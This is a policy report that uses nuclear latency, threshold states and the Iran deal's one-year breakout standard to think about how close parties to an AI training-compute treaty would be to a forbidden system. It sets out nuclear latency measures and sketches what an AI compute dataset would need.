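# Nuclear latency and threshold states as a precedent for unequal AI breakout times

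## What it means to be close to a bomb, or close to a forbidden AI system

Nuclear latency is the technical ability to make nuclear weapons without having made them. A country may acquire it through a large civil nuclear industry or build it deliberately to keep the option of a weapon open, and outsiders often cannot tell which. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Levite and Dalton (2026) count some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons, or a capacity just short of them, between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most stopped or turned back. Japan could probably build a weapon within months, and other governments have tolerated this for decades. Iran also came close, and Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026.

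Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Some researchers want governments to agree not to develop AI beyond a certain level. Countries that signed would still have chips, trained models and skilled people, and some would have far more than others. If the agreement collapsed, some would therefore be closer than others to building a forbidden system. Nuclear diplomats have dealt with similar inequalities for more than half a century, with mixed results.

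### Enrichment and reprocessing

A nuclear weapon needs a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the atom with its own weight) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. Today this is mostly done by spinning uranium gas in long rows of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor from part of the uranium in the fuel. Reprocessing dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

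Both processes also have civilian uses. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if it runs for longer and some of its centrifuges are rearranged. A reprocessing plant that recycles plutonium for power stations already separates the plutonium needed for a bomb.

Fissile material became the usual measure of closeness to a bomb because it is hard to get and comparatively easy to count. Designing a warhead takes serious physics and engineering, but a team can do much of that work in ordinary offices and workshops. Enrichment requires an industrial plant and special materials, such as maraging steel or carbon fibre for the centrifuges. Levite and Dalton call fissile material the critical bottleneck and say it is easier to observe and quantify than the rest of a weapons programme.

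International inspection has the same focus. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a mandate over nuclear material and the activities around it, but no international body has a comparable mandate over warhead design or delivery systems. The agency measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity, the amount it treats as enough for one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

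Counting only kilograms of highly enriched uranium can make a weapons program seem less advanced than it is. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton place states on a scale from general technical competence to warheads mounted on missiles. They treat all the times as rough estimates.

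| Position | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | More than two years | General technical capacity with no weapons purpose |
| Nuclear hedging | More than six months | A deliberate option that it can still reverse |
| Nuclear threshold | Three to six months | Programmes for fissile material, basic weapon design and delivery |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Manufactured parts for a crude first device, and improvised delivery |
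| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart from each other and from delivery vehicles |
| Deliverable weapons | Ready | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft |

States move along this scale at an uneven pace. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but probably did not begin to manufacture weapons until some time in the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa passed through the threshold zone quickly and in secret. Taiwanese officials in the 1970s and 1980s were quite explicit that they wanted to stop at the threshold.

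The scale is problematic because it ranks states by time and intent at once. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capacity that a state accumulates without intending to create a weapons option, and they count a state as at the threshold only if it intends to be there. Yet by their account, Japan could likely develop weapons within months, and there is little public evidence that it has active plans to do so. Japan therefore belongs in the top row of the table by intent, but a row or two further down by time.

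Most scholars use "latency" to mean the capacity to build a nuclear weapon, whatever the motive, and this report uses that wider sense from here on. A threshold state is any state that could make a first nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to, again whatever its motive. Hedging is the only one of the three terms that refers to purpose, and it means deliberately keeping or building the capacity so that the choice stays open. Separating time from intent is useful because a neighbour can estimate the time with help from inspectors and satellites, but must mostly guess at motives, which can change with a new government.

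A state attempts breakout when it openly or detectably abandons a limit and moves as fast as possible toward the forbidden capability. If it does the work in secret, usually at undeclared sites, the attempt is called sneakout. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out until the state has the forbidden capability. For Iran, however, analysts usually count only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which the 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep at about a year.

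Breakout time matters mainly in comparison with how long other governments take to react. They need time to become confident that a violation is happening (detection time), and then more time before a countermeasure takes effect (response time). If detection and response together take longer than breakout, the countermeasure arrives too late.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves lawful

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and nearly every state belongs to it. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, meaning the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV protects an inalienable right to peaceful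 nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Article X allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Together, these articles allow a state to build an enrichment plant, declare it, admit inspectors, stockpile uranium well beyond any civil need and then give notice of withdrawal. Ninety days later the state still has the plant and the uranium, and the treaty no longer binds it. Levite and Dalton list activities with few legitimate peaceful uses, including enriching uranium beyond 20 percent and casting uranium or plutonium metal. None of these is illegal, and the two see no international consensus for banning them.

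According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators widely believed that states interested in the bomb would formally renounce it only if they kept an option for the worst case, and that such states would accept safeguards on all their fissile material as long as they could still produce and store it. Many of the states whose membership mattered most would presumably have refused to join a treaty that banned latency.

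The bargain rested on the expectation that weapons-grade material would stay hard to make and harder to hide, and that states without nuclear weapons would mostly refrain from stockpiling it under a civil pretext. The established nuclear powers were also expected to remain the main users of the material outside safeguards for military purposes other than bombs, such as submarine fuel. Iran broke the expectation of restraint when it enriched uranium to 60 percent, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing.

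At some point on the scale, a state does break its promise. Levite and Dalton put that point roughly where the state has made cores and weapon components, even if it has assembled nothing. This is their interpretation, and the treaty contains no such test. They consider a ban on threshold status politically, legally and technically infeasible, and would instead place heavier transparency obligations on any state that reaches that status.

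### The distance to a forbidden AI system

AI breakout time is the time a party to an AI agreement would need to go from what the agreement allows to the capability it forbids. No such agreement exists, but the most fully drafted proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its working definition of superintelligence is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

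The draft's main provision is a limit on training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. Engineers measure the scale of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Models that existed before the agreement could receive further training only up to 10²³ FLOP.

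Such limits are hard to enforce unless somebody knows where the chips are. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The coalition would also track newly made chips.

The rest are research restrictions, which Scher and colleagues seem least happy about. They include them because better training methods weaken any limit on computation. The amount of uranium in a bomb has shown no similar decline, but according to an estimate they cite, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, without new chips or any change in the rules.

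Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their text on the NPT but tried to close its grey zone. Parties would give up both superintelligence and activities that "materially advance toward" it, whereas the NPT bans only manufacture and acquisition. But parties would keep their hardware. Chips that lawfully run an old model can often train a new one, and switching them over mostly requires changing software.

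A large owner of chips could quickly cross the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in about three hours, and a country with 1,000 would need twelve days. Real training runs waste much of a chip's capacity, which might triple those times.

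Crossing the limit does not by itself give a country the forbidden capability, though. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none of them was a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low as a precaution, because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. If the forbidden system took 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the 100,000-chip data centre would need about four months to train it and the country with 1,000 chips would need more than thirty years. These breakout times depend on the assumed figure, and an AI agreement would have no agreed endpoint for measuring them like the one the significant quantity gives nuclear inspectors.

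Chips are only one reason why some parties would start closer to a forbidden AI system than others. Only a country with its own chip factories could replace or expand its stock if an agreement broke down. Experienced researchers, unpublished methods and the models a party has already trained also matter. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The gap in hardware may be wider. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent is not a neutral judge, but one purpose of American export controls is to widen that gap.

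Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their draft leaves breakout times too short. They write that if the parties dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspection and a credible threat of enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time. Gathering chips into declared sites helps with both, because other parties can more easily monitor those sites and, if necessary, disable them.

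The draft's controls fall mainly on training. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control the running of models as well. At that point, a party's permitted computing power would bring it closer to a forbidden system even if it never began a forbidden training run.

Governments are far from such an agreement. As of early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no limit on AI training, chips or capabilities. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a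 human involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how that will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a Shenzhen agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gave no terms.

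## How nuclear latency is measured, and what an AI measure could copy

Researchers disagree widely about how many states could build a nuclear weapon. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) collects earlier counts, which range from five to 69 states. The highest count includes any country with a civil nuclear programme, while the lowest includes only countries that have no nuclear weapons but can make nuclear fuel on a large scale. The counts refer to different years, but most of the spread comes from the different definitions.

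Careless quotation has added to the confusion. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, provided they could get the fissile material. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traces how later documents altered the remark. Austria's government changed "know-how" to "technical capability", and Greenpeace wrote that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. The parties to an AI agreement would be just as tempted to quote whichever number suited them, so they would benefit from agreeing early on what they are counting.

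### Counting industries

The oldest measures count industries. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), Stephen Meyer checked each country for ten things: mining, uranium deposits, metallurgists, steel, a construction workforce, chemical engineers, nitric acid, electricity, nuclear scientists, and specialists in explosives and electronics. He could not count the scientists directly, so he assumed a country had enough of them if it had run a research reactor for three years. He assumed it had the explosives and electronics specialists if it made cars, or if it assembled cars and made radios and televisions. By these tests, 34 countries had the latent capacity to make nuclear weapons in 1982.

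Richard Stoll extended Meyer's data to 1992 and changed one rule. He credited every country with uranium from 1970 onwards, because he thought anyone could easily buy it on the world market (McKinney 2019, *Reactive Latency*). He regarded all ten items as necessary, so he excluded any country that failed one, and he counted 48 countries that passed in 1992. North Korea failed three that year, although the IAEA discovered that it had taken fuel rods containing plutonium out of its Yongbyon reactor in each of the three previous years.

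Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) dropped mining, steel and construction because they were too easily available. They also restored a uranium test, which a country could pass with its own deposits or with uranium it had already obtained. Each of the seven remaining items was worth one point. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all got the top score for 2001. All four had research reactors, but Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that none had a power reactor or any way to make fissile material.

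Sagan found a stranger result in the same data when he compared Trinidad and Tobago with North Korea. The scores below follow from the items he says each country lacked in 2001.

| Item (and how Jo and Gartzke tested for it) | Trinidad and Tobago | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium (deposits, or uranium already produced) | No | Yes |
| Metallurgists (crude steel or aluminium output) | Yes | Yes |
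| Chemical engineers (nitric or sulphuric acid output) | Yes | No |
| Nitric acid capacity (acid and fertiliser output) | Yes | No |
| Electricity (installed capacity or equivalent output) | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear scientists (three years of a research reactor) | No | Yes |
| Explosives and electronics specialists (cars, radios, televisions) | Yes | No |
| Score out of seven | 5 | 4 |

North Korea tested a bomb five years later. South Africa also fell short of seven points because it lacked chemical engineers and nitric acid, even though it had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kg of highly enriched uranium under safeguards.

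Adding points is a problem because it lets one item make up for another. In the index, a car factory compensates for the lack of a reactor, even though it cannot produce plutonium. Sagan thinks such indices measure what he calls nuclear self-sufficiency, meaning whether a state could eventually build a bomb without outside help. This differs from how quickly it could build one. No nuclear power has ever built a bomb entirely alone, and even the American and Soviet programmes drew on German scientists, foreign allies or spies.

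### Counting plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach counted the plants that make fissile material. Their dataset lists the 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants they could trace between 1939 and 2012. They searched the records of all 69 countries that had built a research reactor and added a plant only if two independent sources confirmed it. Each entry gives the plant's dates, technology and size (laboratory, pilot or commercial). It also records whether the plant had a military purpose, whether the state built it secretly or with foreign help, and whether it was under safeguards.

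They then call a country latent if it has at least one plant in operation. By this standard, 31 countries have had the capacity to build a bomb at some time, and ten of them went on to build one.

Trinidad now drops out. It had no research reactor, so Fuhrmann and Tkach did not search it for plants, whereas North Korea had already separated plutonium. But North Korea's score still depends on whether the rule counts plants that are shut down. North Korea had shut its reprocessing plant in 1994 under a deal with the United States and did not restart it until 2003. If only running plants count, North Korea in 2001 also scores zero, which is absurd because it could simply have turned the plant back on.

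A yes-or-no rule also counts a laboratory the same as an industrial complex. About 40 percent of the entries are laboratories. Romania and Algeria, with one facility each, count as latent just as Japan and the Netherlands do, although the latter two have commercial plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach concede that the rule is generous and invite other researchers to leave out the small sites.

Counting the plants does not solve this. China, France, India, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each built ten or more, but a state can make enough material for a modest arsenal in a few large plants. The count also depends on how relocations are recorded. Iran gained a second entry when it moved its enrichment work from a company site in Tehran to Natanz. A public version of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, has 253 entries, twelve more than the article, so anyone who quotes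 a total should say which source it came from.

Whether scholars measure latency by industries or by plants can change what they conclude about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jo and Gartzke found that the spread of nuclear technology outweighed the treaty's restraining effect and wrote that enthusiasm for the treaty "appears to be misplaced". In 2006, Jacques Hymans used Stoll's rising count to argue that controls on nuclear supplies were becoming less useful because so many states already had the capacity.

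The measures don't support either argument well. Jo and Gartzke had no data on how nuclear knowledge spread, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. That number rises every year whatever governments do, and Sagan reasonably objects that it cannot show that the treaty sped up the spread of anything. In the plant data, the number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing has been roughly constant since the early 1970s, just after the treaty took effect. In 1987, the year with the most plants in operation, only 22 countries were running any. This steady number removes most of the evidence that dozens of states drew close to a bomb while the treaty was in force, though it does not prove that the treaty worked, since cost and export controls could also explain it.

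### Inferring a hidden proficiency

Jo and Gartzke weight all seven points equally, although a reactor is surely stronger evidence of nuclear proficiency than an aluminium smelter. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object to this and to the assumption that the data contain no errors. They infer a country's proficiency, which can't be observed directly, from what the country does, as an examiner infers a pupil's ability from answers to easy and hard questions.

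Their model comes from item response theory, which testing agencies use for exactly that purpose. *Variable Selection in Latent Regression IRT Models via Knockoffs* (2022) describes how the OECD applies it to PISA, an international school test. The OECD first estimates the properties of each question from all countries' answers, then uses them to estimate how proficient the students are. The standard version, with two parameters for each question, is:

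P(yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)])

In the nuclear case, yᵢⱼ is 1 if country i carries out activity j in a given year and 0 otherwise. The country's hidden proficiency that year is θᵢ. The activity's difficulty, bⱼ, is the proficiency at which a country has an even chance of carrying it out, and aⱼ sets how steeply that chance rises with proficiency. The value of aⱼ is high for an activity that nearly all proficient states and hardly any others carry out, and low for one that governments take up for many different reasons.

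An example with invented numbers shows how this produces weights. Suppose two activities are equally difficult, with b = 1, and we want to know whether a country's proficiency is 2 or 0. If the first activity has a = 3, a country at 2 has a 95 percent chance of carrying it out and a country at 0 has a 5 percent chance, so seeing it favours the higher figure by about twenty to one. If the second has a = 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, so seeing it favours the higher figure by less than two to one. The model estimates the a's and b's from the data, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how many points to give an activity such as building a reactor.

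*v_clear_df*, the documentation for a copy of the data, lists 16 yes-or-no indicators for 8,086 country-years, starting in 1938. They include Jo and Gartzke's seven kinds of item, along with enrichment, reprocessing, two types of reactor, nuclear tests and submarines. The last three are whether the state explored, pursued or possessed nuclear weapons. Martinec reports in *Almost Nuclear*, a set of slides summarising the research, that weapons exploration, reprocessing and power plants were relatively noisy indicators. The result for reprocessing is surprising, though perhaps less so given that many of the world's fissile material plants were laboratories.

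Smith and Spaniel estimate the model with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each score. This seems to me the most useful part of their approach, because other researchers can carry that uncertainty into their own calculations, which they can't do with only a score of five out of seven.

ν-CLEAR is an awkward measure of latency, though, because its indicators include tests and arsenals, so nuclear-armed states rank at the top almost automatically. A country that could build a bomb but never tried gets a "no" for exploration, pursuit, testing and possession, and each "no" lowers its estimate, even if its plants and engineers are excellent. "Proficiency", Smith and Spaniel's own word, describes the score better than "latency". Martinec also notes that the model does not explicitly account for change over time or for links between activities.

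### Estimates in years

None of these scores shows how long a state would need to build a bomb, which is what a worried neighbour wants to know. Albert Wohlstetter's team tried to estimate this in *Swords from Plowshares* (1977). They estimated that nine states with access to fissile material, including Japan, West Germany and Taiwan, could make a bomb within a year. Fifteen others, which had a reactor but no separated material, would need four years, and all other states would need at least six.

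The team based its figures on American experience and called them rough. Some were very rough. For example, the team put Israel in the four-year group, although according to Levite and Dalton, US intelligence had believed since 1968 that Israel could assemble weapons very quickly.

In a much more detailed study, Robert Harney and colleagues (2006) listed 196 tasks between a stock of uranium ore concentrate and a first weapon, and worked out which could run in parallel. They estimated that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks, or about four years. That may be too long, because the schedule allows 40 weeks to finalise the weapon's design, and Sagan doubts that a government in a hurry would follow American habits of careful testing, especially if it had bought a design. But Harney's team also assumed American levels of competence, which would make the estimate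 too short, and Sagan could not tell which error is larger.

A 2005 report by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the histories of many countries instead. Eighteen had shown interest in centrifuge enrichment, but only seven succeeded in production, after an average of 14 years. Nineteen had shown interest in reprocessing, and 13 succeeded, after an average of ten years. Including the failures was wise, but the averages are less helpful because they mix rich countries that started early with poorer ones that faced stricter export controls. Sagan concluded that a general measure of latency is probably unattainable, since two states with the same equipment may take very different lengths of time to build a weapon. Analysts of Iran's programme later avoided part of this difficulty by timing only the enrichment step.

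### Skills, organisations and intent

These differences arise partly because a plant depends on the people who run it. Hymans argues that states under highly personal rule, where leaders buy loyalty with public money and nobody can check them, will take longer to master nuclear technology and fail more often. In Romania, Elena Ceauşescu, the president's wife, ran the nuclear programme and chose scientists largely by whether they would promote her for the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Libya's programme was also run ineptly.

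But Hymans put North Korea in the same group, and it produced fissile material and tested a bomb despite sanctions. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was corrupt, and frightened laboratory officials exaggerated their progress. Yet after the 1991 Gulf War, outsiders discovered that Iraq had come much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. Bad management slows a programme, but it would be rash to assume a fixed delay.

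The plant count does not measure intent. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, some countries are considering building their own enrichment plants as insurance against a shortage, because Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity and a US law will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Such a plant would make its owner "latent", just as a plant built to keep a weapon option open would.

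Adding politics does seem to improve prediction. In a separate statistical model, PNNL researchers tried to reproduce which states had explored, pursued or acquired weapons, and did better with social factors included than with technical factors alone. They admitted that the model was imperfectly calibrated. Forecasting whether a state will build a bomb is also of little help in estimating how fast it could.

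Levite and Dalton list five attributes of a threshold state, and a count of fissile material covers only one of them. The state also needs the people and facilities to design a warhead and make its parts work together (weaponisation), delivery vehicles that can carry the warhead, and the procedures, training and command arrangements for using such a weapon (militarisation). The fifth attribute is a policy and strategy for stopping short of the bomb while keeping the ability to build one.

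Suppose one state has plenty of near-weapons-grade uranium but no workable warhead, and another has a tested warhead design and suitable missiles but little uranium. A material count puts the first state ahead, and that state may well be closer to a crude device. But the second could have a deliverable weapon sooner if it obtained enough uranium.

Measuring all five would be better in principle, but much harder. Levite and Dalton expect even well-informed experts to disagree. Insiders may never have assembled a whole weapon and may underestimate the work. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace that was not technically feasible. Foreign experts tend to judge by how their own country did it, sometimes decades earlier. I think this is a reason to publish the parts of an assessment separately instead of merging them into one score.

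### What an AI dataset would need

The plant dataset is the best of these examples for an AI measure to copy, mainly because it lists facilities that other people can check. An AI dataset could have one entry per data centre, with its location, owner, chips and dates. Each entry should also give capacity in operations per second, because a simple count of sites would ignore differences in size, as it did with the laboratories.

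Such a count would treat two data centres as equal even if one had fifteen times the computing capacity of the other. Electricity use would also mislead, because some chips do more work than others with the same amount of energy. Even an accurate capacity figure does not measure the skill of the people using the data centre.

An AI measure also needs a threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would make parties declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That may suit a register, but using it to test latency would be like counting every country with a research reactor as a latent nuclear state. A test with some connection to breakout might be whether an actor could perform 10²⁷ operations within a year, the purely illustrative figure from the previous section, which would take about 32,000 H100s working at full capacity. Since nobody knows the right threshold, the dataset should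 store the capacities and let users apply their own thresholds.

Idle chips should count in full if they are installed and have power, because their owner could start using them the same day. Discounting them would understate how quickly the owner could act, just as discounting North Korea's closed reprocessing plant would understate its nuclear latency. Chips in a warehouse should be counted separately, because someone still has to find a building, cooling and electricity for them.

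Rented chips are harder to assign to a country, and the nuclear datasets offer little help with them. A company can use a data centre on another continent without owning any of its chips. Its home country then has more computing power than its own data centres provide, but only until the host country cuts off the service. I would record the host, the owner and the main users separately, and calculate each country's capacity with and without what it rents abroad. The figure that includes rented chips matters for a violation that nobody has noticed yet, and the figure that excludes them matters for an open breakout, when the host could cut off access. Rental contracts are mostly private, so this part of the dataset would probably depend on declarations by the companies or their governments.

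An AI dataset should give a range for each capacity estimate, as ν-CLEAR does, and record how thoroughly its compilers searched each country. Of the 31 countries with enrichment or reprocessing, 21 built at least one plant in secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach think journalists are fairly good at finding such plants eventually, but discovery that slow may come too late for AI.

It would also help to know which missing piece holds a country back most. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, an NSSPI project at Texas A&M University, aimed to find this out by tracing the possible routes to a bomb, so that inspectors could concentrate on the critical pieces. The answer is less certain for AI than for uranium. Large stocks of chips are a bottleneck only while a forbidden system needs them, and a party that stole a finished model would not have to train it. The dataset would therefore need at least rough entries for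 research staff, unpublished methods and existing models, which satellite images can't show.

Nuclear datasets also go out of date. Zhang (2026) reports that China's national nuclear company commissioned two large centrifuge plants in 2023 and began building two more in late 2024, which may start operating as early as late 2026. A dataset that ends in 2012 includes none of these plants. Adding them would largely bring it up to date, because a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in 2012 can still do so if its owner has maintained it.

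With AI, the breakout time implied by an old entry gets shorter as training requirements fall. If the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite continues, a data centre that would need 120 days to train some forbidden system could do it with the same chips in 40 days a year later, and in about 13 days the year after that. An inspector who only counted the chips would not detect this ninefold speedup.

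A ν-CLEAR for AI would have the same problem. The standard equation gives each activity a fixed difficulty, bⱼ, but training a model of a given ability gets easier every year, so bⱼ would have to fall over time. The rate of that fall would be hard to estimate, because the AI data cover only a few leading countries over a few years, while the nuclear data cover thousands of country-years. Until there is more data, a table of capacities that gives the date and assumed training requirement for each figure would probably be more useful to negotiators than a single score.

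## How the Iran deal's one-year breakout standard worked

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the clearest case of governments designing an agreement around an estimate of breakout time. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions.

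The American negotiators chose a breakout time first and derived the equipment limits from it. According to a former US nuclear security official in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), they were told to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, an outline from April 2015, put Iran's breakout time at that point at two to three months.

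Breakout time depends on how much uranium a country has, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges the country can run and how good they are. The former official compared these factors to sliders. Negotiators could let Iran keep more uranium if it gave up more centrifuges, or the reverse, and still keep breakout time at one year.

### The limits and their expiry dates

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) is the final text agreed by Iran and the powers negotiating with it, which Europeans call the E3/EU+3. It let Iran keep 5,060 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, its main plant, and all had to be IR-1s, its first and least capable model. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but could not enrich uranium there. The rest went into storage at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could hold no more than 300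 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and could enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent.

The research limits kept better centrifuges from shortening the breakout time. For ten years Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, in small numbers, and it had to remix the enriched and depleted gas afterwards so that the tests added nothing to its stock of enriched uranium. From the end of year eight it could start making up to 200 per year of each of its two best models, the IR-6 and IR-8, at first without rotors, the part that spins. Six months later it could test up to 30 of each.

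Plutonium needed separate rules. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that would have produced plutonium well suited to weapons. American officials had left the reactor out of the breakout estimate because it was unfinished. Iran agreed to fill the openings in the original core vessel with concrete, rebuild the reactor to a design that makes little plutonium, and ship the used fuel abroad.

The clock for most limits started in January 2016.

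| Limit | Duration | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s enriching; only small tests of advanced models | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to 3.67 percent; 300 kg stock; no enrichment at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No reprocessing; no additional heavy-water reactors | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
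| Export of Arak's used fuel | Life of the reactor | None |

Some terms weakened between April and July. Under the White House outline, Iran would give up reprocessing indefinitely. In the final text, Iran gave it up for 15 years and said it did not intend to start afterwards.

### From centrifuges to months

To trade uranium against centrifuges, the negotiators needed a common unit. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of enrichment whatever the machine or the starting material. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium in which the share of uranium-235 is f. It turns out P kilograms of product with a higher share p, and T kilograms of waste, called tails, with a lower share t. The effort is:

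SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x)·ln[(1 − x)/x]

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either isotope, so the formula measures how far the plant has separated the isotopes. Since no material disappears, F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·t.

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If Iran started from natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) and left tails at 0.35 percent, it would need about 6,900 kg of feed and 5,020 separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson use a round 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. Tails at 0.3 percent would raise the requirement to 5,360 SWU, and tails at 0.4 percent would lower it to 4,730.

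The permitted stock reduces this work because it is already partly enriched. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kg of the gas contains 203 kg of uranium. Enriching each kilogram to 3.67 percent takes about 4.25 SWU, so about 860 SWU of the work is already done. That leaves 4,160 SWU for the 5,060 centrifuges.

Breakout time depends on the output of each IR-1 centrifuge. Heinonen and Henderson report that Iran put this at 0.66 SWU a year and Washington at 0.9 to 1.0. They suspected it was 1.3, because the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said in 2014 that the machines yielded a little less than 2, apparently in a different unit.

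| Output per IR-1 (SWU a year) | Months from natural uranium only | Months using the 300 kg stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| 1.0 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 1.3 | 9.2 | 7.6 |

Simple division using the US government's own figures gives a breakout time of ten or eleven months, not the official "at least one year". According to *Uranium*, a chapter of a Belfer Center guide to the deal, one reason for the difference is that the official estimate also reflected the arrangement of the centrifuges at Natanz, which was poorly suited to producing highly enriched uranium. A newer toy model in *Coming Up Short*, an essay on Iranian breakout, gives nine months under the deal's limits, or closer to a year if it includes the time Iran would spend rearranging its centrifuges.

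The formula seems to underestimate breakout time. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, put the capacity Iran was using at about 31,400 SWU a year. Dividing 5,020 SWU by that rate gives two months, but they estimated that Iran would need five and a half months if it started from natural uranium. A plant can't apply all its capacity to the right material at once, so the months in the table are better read as lower bounds.

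If each centrifuge performed 1 separative work unit (SWU) per year, another 100 kg of the enriched uranium gas the deal permitted would have shortened breakout by about three weeks. Removing some 350 centrifuges would have restored the original breakout time.

### The centrifuges in storage

The official estimate left out the roughly 13,000 centrifuges in the warehouse. In the New York Times in June 2015, Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas called this laughable and put the real breakout time at about three months. He also assumed that Iran could keep large amounts of enriched uranium in solid form and that a bomb would need less than the standard quantity.

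The point about solid uranium was the easiest to answer, since the 300 kg limit covers other chemical forms as well as gas. Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, addressed the point about centrifuges in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. Centrifuges take time to install and balance, and they break if the work is sloppy. In its fastest year, 2012–13, Iran installed about 6,000. Nephew also thought that a government risking so much on a first bomb would want enough uranium to be sure it worked.

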